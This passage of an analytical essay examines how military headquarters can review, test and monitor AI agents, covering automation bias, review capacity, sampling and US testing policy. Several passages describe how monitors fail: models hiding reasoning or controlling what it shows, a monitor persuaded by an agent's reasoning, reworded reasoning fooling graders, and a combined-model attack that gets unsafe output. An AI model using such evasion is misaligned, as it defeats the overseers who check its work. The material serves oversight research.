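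People can also trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In the experiment, both groups kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

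The result for cadets is encouraging, but the task was easier than reviewing an agent's report. Cadets saw the aircraft themselves and committed to an answer before they got any advice. A reviewer usually sees the agent's draft first and may never see the photograph it is based on. The experiment also couldn't measure how often people miss something because the machine didn't mention it, which is the main danger when an agent chooses what to include.

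People seem less prone to automation bias once they know enough about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn ran the same test on 9,000 adults and found more of this bias among people with a little knowledge of AI than among people with a lot.

Better agents may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an agent's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, but reviewers relaxed and caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, errors would remain in 0.4% of the reviewed products, the same as before.

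People defer to language models too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al.) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants that included a business problem GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve this problem than those who worked without it, although the figures and interview notes they were given pointed to the right answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the weakness is in the people who use it, and a newer model's wrong answers are likely to be more convincing.

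### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already have more machine-written work than their staff can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI in June 2025. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

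| Measure | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. When US Army officers had more mandatory training than they had days for, they reacted in much the same way and signed the reports anyway.

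The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly despite the thinner review. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Exceeding human review capacity therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large increase in visible errors. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the mistakes, the models made fewer of them, or the human reviewers had never caught many. The study's data don't show which.

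Reverts are a narrow measure, though, because developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. Reverts also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Even if the share of changes that fail stays steady, the number of failures grows with the total. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. A headquarters has to deal with the number of wrong reports, whatever their share of the total.

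*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's figures on more than 10,000 developers. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. They recorded 9% more bugs, so errors again rose much more slowly than output.

These results transfer poorly to intelligence work. The company could do without some human review because faulty software crashes or draws customer complaints. A wrong estimate of an enemy's intentions may never produce such a signal, so human review is often the only check a headquarters has.

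*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of code changes that had no traces of AI, and usually a somewhat smaller share of changes that did. The rate fell below 30% for developers the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. It was only about 50% for this group even before agents were common, so agents don't explain the whole gap.

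*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted code changes closed without any explicit review. Changes from contributors who didn't own the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a new analyst's AI-written report getting less scrutiny than a veteran's.

### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon already uses AI to write reports that Congress relies on, as Ars Technica described on 16 June 2026 in *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that AI could take five hours to draft an annual report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Earlier in the year, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said that a short-staffed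 team had used GenAI.mil to write one in about a week. The team told him it was their best report in five years.

The people who judged that report had also produced it, and neither official described how anyone checked its facts. Hashmag, a Greek site that carried a version of the Ars Technica story, notes that it is unclear how the Pentagon checks these reports. Hale writes that one official said few people read the mandated reports. If so, dropping some of them might be better than automating them, because an error in a report that nobody reads can stay on file for years.

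Some of the time saved could go to a proper review. If a team saves 195 hours on a report and spends 40 of them checking its claims against the original records, it still saves 155. But a rule requiring this review would also need enforcement. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's report in which officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines.

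### How long people spend on a target

Public evidence about how long people spend approving machine-suggested targets is thin and disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing anonymous officers, reported that intelligence officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are likely wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute targeting errors to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. Neither account is a measurement, and the two explanations are compatible, since a commander who accepts low confidence has less reason to demand a long review.

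The available figures on American targeting cover speed and staff numbers. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people spent 12 hours doing nothing but reviewing the roughly 1,000 targets that Claude reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. That is enough to read a summary and look at a recent photograph, but not to redo the analysis. How many people reviewed those targets, and for how long, isn't public.

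### Sampling, ranking and limits

Checking a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate, though it won't catch most errors. If the four reviewers check 300 randomly chosen products, which takes them about a day, and find six serious errors, the error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. If they find none, it is probably below 1%. The true rate will be somewhat higher, because reviewers miss some errors. To find out how many they miss, a headquarters can plant reports containing known errors in the review queue, much as airports add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. It would have to make sure no planted reports left the queue.

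Reviewers can use the same time better by checking the most consequential products first. Suppose four of the 40 products each hour could lead to a strike or another action that is hard to reverse. Checking those four takes a third of the reviewers' time. If errors are evenly spread, random review would miss an average of about 1.5 serious errors a day in such products, while ranked review would miss about 0.4. Most of the 15 errors missed each day would still get through, but in products that do less harm.

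Staff cannot always tell which products will matter. The outdated entry for the school in Minab sat in a database for years before anybody acted on it. Staff therefore also need to check a claim when somebody first proposes to act on it, which is earlier than officials did with the Chinese ship. The ranking should use plain criteria, such as whether a product could lead to the use of force, because agents are poor at judging which of their answers are doubtful.

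A headquarters can also limit how much its agents produce. If they stop at 12 products an hour, the reviewers can check everything, and only about one serious error a day will get through. But the headquarters loses 28 products an hour, one of which might have warned of an attack. A limit therefore suits orders and target proposals better than warnings, which agents could still send out marked as unchecked. Making products quicker to check also lets reviewers cover a larger share of them, without reducing output. If links from each claim to its source cut a review from 20 minutes to 10, the same four people could check 24 products an hour.

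### A second model as checker

A second model can read all 40 products without fatigue. Reviewers in software companies already rely on such help. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used AI to understand a proposed change, and 25% to decide which changes most needed their attention. Only 1% had no experience of AI review. In interviews, some suggested they had turned to AI because of the growing volume. Central Command now also uses Maven to reassess the intelligence behind targets.

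The benefit of a second model depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the table, the second model catches 80% of the errors it can recognise and wrongly flags 5% of good products. Reviewers check the flagged products first and spend their remaining time on others chosen at random.

| Policy | Serious errors per day | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers check 30% at random | 19 | 15 |
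| Second model can't recognise half of the errors | 19 | 11 |
| Second model can recognise every error | 19 | 6 |
| Fourteen reviewers check everything | 19 | 4 |
| Agents stop at 12 products an hour | 6 | 1 |

Developers train models in similar ways and on much of the same text, so a model that checks an agent's work may make the same errors as the agent. If both read the same outdated record, both will treat it as current. The agent's explanation can also persuade the checking model as much as it would a person, as happened when Anthropic's monitoring program read Mythos 5's reasoning.

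A headquarters can make a checking model less likely to miss the same errors as the agent by choosing one from another developer and giving it sources the agent didn't use. It can also withhold the agent's explanation from the checker and ask a narrow question, such as whether a given passage supports a given claim. It should plant errors to measure how well these steps work, because models from different developers may still share many blind spots.

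Withholding the reasoning has a drawback, because a checker can sometimes use it to find where a mistake began. If an agent writes that it is assuming a bridge carries 70 tonnes, a second model can flag the assumption. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reading both its actions and its reasoning.

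Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue as models become more intelligent. They found that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing. A model's ability to do this and its ability to control its written reasoning are both imperfect measures of how hard it is to monitor.

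Researchers study unwritten reasoning mainly because a model might use it to hide harmful plans, but it can also hide honest mistakes. If an agent settles on the wrong load limit without writing it down, neither a person nor a second model can find the assumption in its log. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things monitoring can detect, but warns that many of the methods are new and their limits are poorly understood. A staff would be safer with a checker that compares claims with source documents, because that check still works when the agent shows no reasoning.

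### Keeping reviewers skilled

All of these remedies depend on people who can recognise a wrong answer, and using agents may gradually leave fewer of them. Analysts learn to judge evidence by writing assessments and finding out where they went wrong. If agents write the first drafts, new analysts get less of that practice. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ability to check AI output is found mostly among experienced developers, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode it.

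Some early evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a growth 28% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

Each week, a headquarters could have its analysts write some assessments without an agent, on questions that an agent is also answering. The analysts would keep in practice, and comparing the two versions would reveal evidence that one had left out. Each assessment would take several hours, which a busy staff will be tempted to spend checking the agent output already waiting for review.

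## Whether imperfect agents are worth using, and what testing would show it

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, so a headquarters that uses agents will sometimes act on a mistake. Banning agents would not prevent this, because human staffs also make mistakes, and their work is slow. Whether an agent is worth using depends on how well the headquarters performs a particular task with and without it, and hardly anybody has published such comparisons.

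### The case for using agents now

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) makes the case at length. The company builds planning and warning agents for the Pentagon and also evaluates AI models, so it stands to profit from much of what it recommends.

In its account, military staffs still work much as Britain's air defences did in 1940, when people in an underground room combined radar reports by hand and moved wooden figures across a map. Today's staffs are larger and use PowerPoint, but planning can still take months and produce binders of fixed options. Scale AI compares a side with agents to a chess player who makes three moves for every one of the opponent's. It warns that China is developing an AI "command brain" for battle planning, and counts 81 Chinese government projects using language models that began in the first half of 2024. It also concedes that many Chinese military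 systems are immature and that China has not fought a large war since 1979. (The paper calls that war Sino-Soviet, but China fought it against Vietnam.)

Pentagon officials make similar arguments about speed. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that one official described the aim as helping troops identify targets faster so they could strike sooner. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI bots during the Iran war to convert top-secret intelligence to the lower "secret" level within seconds so they could share it with drone operators. In July, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators and said "Let the AI do it", according to Stassis's *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026).

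Advocates also argue that people find a tool's faults by using it. Scale AI wants the armed forces to "experiment, fail fast, and evolve". It recommends putting agents into large war games throughout the year and pitting staffs that have agents against staffs that don't. This is good advice, because the organisers of a war game know the true situation and nobody dies if an agent makes a mistake. But the argument supports using agents in exercises much more than it supports using untested ones in operations.

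Scale AI says the main obstacle is now military culture rather than technology. That is hard to reconcile with its observation that most benchmarks test models in the abstract, not as part of a system in the field.

### The case for caution

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but said people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it". His colleague Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman expected AI to handle administrative tasks, and Melissa Johnson, the command's head of acquisition, said it should enhance operators' judgement, not replace it.

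Bradley does not oppose AI. In August he said that faster intelligence work had enabled missions that special forces could not have carried out years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also want the Pentagon to adopt AI widely, but they think the Pentagon can't evaluate the systems it is fielding. They recall that in 2003 Patriot air defence batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three aircrew. Patriot did one job and had been tested for decades, while language models do many jobs and change every few months. The case also shows that people can die when a fault is discovered only through use.

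Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing would speed up adoption, because commanders use only the tools they trust. This may be true of targeting, but the growth of GenAI.mil to well over a million users suggests that office staff don't wait for test results.

### What divides them

Much of the disagreement arises because advocates usually compare agents with an overworked staff, while sceptics compare them with a careful analyst. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Yet with AI the same corps matched the efficiency of a targeting unit that had about 2,000 more people, according to a Georgetown University case study that AP describes. These findings are compatible, because people still made the crucial decisions and a small, fast team isn't necessarily accurate. The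 fairest baseline is the staff that would otherwise do the job, with the time and people it would really have. Testers should compare that staff's work with and without the agent.

The value of speed varies just as much. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, and a swarm of drones can arrive faster than people can respond. But if ships need six hours to reach a strait, finishing the plan half an hour sooner may change nothing. Speed can also leave people too little time for the checks that make it safe. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

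The two sides are closest on whether errors can be reversed. Scale AI would give agents more freedom where effects are urgent, tightly limited or largely reversible. It expects strikes on individuals, fighting in cities and actions that could escalate a war to need a direct human decision, "even at some cost in tempo". The hard cases are both urgent and irreversible, as the Patriot cases were. Some office errors are irreversible too, such as when one of Conley's bots leaves a top-secret detail in the version it sends out.

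Finally, using these agents reveals their faults only if somebody notices and reports them. Kane and Chaudhry say nobody knows how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. An analyst who admits to sending out something a chatbot made up risks punishment, and Army officers have a history of signing reports they knew to be false. Civil aviation had a similar problem, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties. The argument for learning through use would be much stronger if analysts could report their mistakes in the same way.

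### The same error rate in three tasks

An agent is worth using on a task if

value of time saved > (agent's error rate − staff's error rate) × cost of an error,

where both rates count only errors that get past review. Suppose the agent's rate is 2% and the staff's is 1%. The table measures everything in hours of staff work, and all its values are invented.

| Task | Value of time saved | Cost of one error | Loss from extra errors | Result |
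|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a supply summary | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | Gain of 1.9 |
| Identifying a building as a target | 2 | 10,000 | 100 | Loss of 98 |
| Identifying a missile launcher about to fire | 200 | 10,000 | 100 | Gain of 100 |

An error in the supply summary sends a lorry out with the wrong load, which takes ten hours to correct. The 10,000 hours are the work a commander would accept to prevent one mistaken strike, or about five years of one person's work. No amount of work is equivalent to a life, but a commander who limits how long staff may check each target makes a similar trade-off without stating it.

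The agent would be worth using for the supply summary as long as it made fewer than one extra error in every five products. For the building, the limit is one in 5,000. The limit is higher for the launcher, at one in 50, because a fast identification might prevent an attack. If the agent made fewer errors than the staff, it would be the better choice for all three tasks.

If a supply summary lists ammunition that a battalion doesn't have, soldiers may die, so a headquarters should classify a product by the decisions that depend on it. A favourable test result can't justify a strike by itself, because the law of war applies however much time the agent saves.

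### What a run of successes proves

An agent that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a large number of trials, n, with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

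| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Grading time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 hours |

A staff could test the supply agent in an afternoon, while the agent that identifies buildings would need thousands of cases with known answers. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% limit from 300 to about 475. An agent that proposes 1,000 targets a day could meet the strictest standard in the table and still get one wrong every ten days.

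The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the agent either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

Tests must also cover the conditions in which an agent will be used. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested software for spotting intruders on security cameras. According to Scale AI, the software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but was of little use at dawn and dusk. The centre advised bases to halve the number of guards by day and night, and to use all of them at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather. Even three hundred successful tests at noon would not have revealed the problem at dusk. An enemy can also change conditions deliberately, for example by using new decoys.

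A model update weakens the evidence from earlier tests because the new model may fail where the old one succeeded. Grading 30,000 trials within Hegseth's 30-day limit for fielding new models would take about 60 people working full time. Software can grade some tasks, such as adding up fuel, but not most intelligence estimates. Testers could start with the cases the old model failed, but they would still need fresh trials to set a new upper limit on the failure rate.

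### A study of military testing methods

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how much confidence existing testing methods can justify. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

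| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| The connected systems stay the same | The agent can gain new tools and partner agents after testing |
| Repeated trials are independent | Small early differences grow, and memory can link one run to the next |
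| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events develop |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Each agent works from text that another agent wrote |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent may act faster than the person can follow |

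The fifth assumption matters most for a headquarters that tests an agent once and then relies on the result. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent tracks the ships in an area and passes that information from one watch to the next. Over time, its memory mixes observations with the agent's own inferences, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The software hasn't changed, so no rule requires a new test.

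Richard and colleagues recommend replacing a broad claim, such as "the agent can support planning", with narrower ones that testers can check. A developer would first state the role and conditions in which staff may trust the agent, as makers of driverless cars do for roads, weather and speeds, although an enemy's behaviour is harder to list than types of road. Testers would then grade the agent's steps as well as its answer, and software would block actions that break a written rule. If another model does the grading, testers must check it too. In one experiment the researchers cite, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the grader's rate of false positives by up to 90%.

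To detect change, testers would first measure the agent's normal variation by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. They would investigate any later behaviour outside that range. They could also keep a frozen copy of the tested agent and periodically give it the same inputs as the agent in service. If the two behave differently, a likely cause is the memory the agent in service has accumulated, and testers can change its contents to find which item is responsible.

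For teams of agents, the researchers suggest planting known errors where one agent hands work to another and tracing how far the errors spread. They also suggest testing attacks on the whole team, not just on each member. In an experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone.

The study's largest gap is human supervision. Richard and colleagues identify it as a weakened assumption but propose no tests for it, because that would require experiments on people. They leave military authorities to decide how much variation or error is acceptable. They did not test any agents, and many of the methods they recommend are new and unproven in command work. Their sources were public, so they may have missed classified programmes that have already solved some of these problems.

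Some of the assumptions are also easier to restore than the study implies. A headquarters can erase an agent's memory after every task and fix the list of tools it may use. With these restrictions, an agent that tracks activity at sea for weeks would lose much of its value, but one that translates messages or adds up fuel figures would lose very little.

### What US policy requires

American policy calls for testing but is much more specific about speed. Kane and Chaudhry describe the main documents:

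| Document | What it requires or permits | What was missing in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Acceleration Strategy, January 2026 | New models within 30 days of release; a board may waive testing rules that are not in law | Guidance on how to do this safely |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | "Reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" AI that complies with law and policy; standard testing methods | A responsible office and money |
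| National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 | Authorises a testing environment, an evaluation team and a body to assign accountability | All three, although their deadlines had passed |
| Joint Publication 3-60, on targeting | Positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and legal review before a strike | Enough time for analysts to do this at the pace of the Iran campaign |

Kane and Chaudhry mention no minimum accuracy that a model must reach before staff may use it. The Pentagon's approval process for software is demanding and often takes 12 to 18 months, but it checks whether a program endangers the network, not whether its answers are right. They would speed up this security check and keep a separate accuracy test that nobody can waive.

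The Pentagon currently relies largely on vendor-provided benchmarks. Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The separate office for responsible AI is also understaffed. A congressional audit found nearly half of the department's responsible AI plan unfinished, and the main coordinating council went months without meeting, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

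CNN's sources described the same gap from the users' side. They said the government had no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce, and officials warned of "catastrophic miscalculations", according to The Jerusalem Post. Besides better tests before release, analysts need a rule for what they must check each time they use a chatbot, because even a well-tested one will sometimes invent a cargo.

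Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, some of which already do classified evaluations. Testers would compare each new model with human analysts on real operational data, and measure how closely people check the model's output when working at wartime speed. Measuring these checks would begin to provide the evidence on supervision that Richard and colleagues leave for later research.
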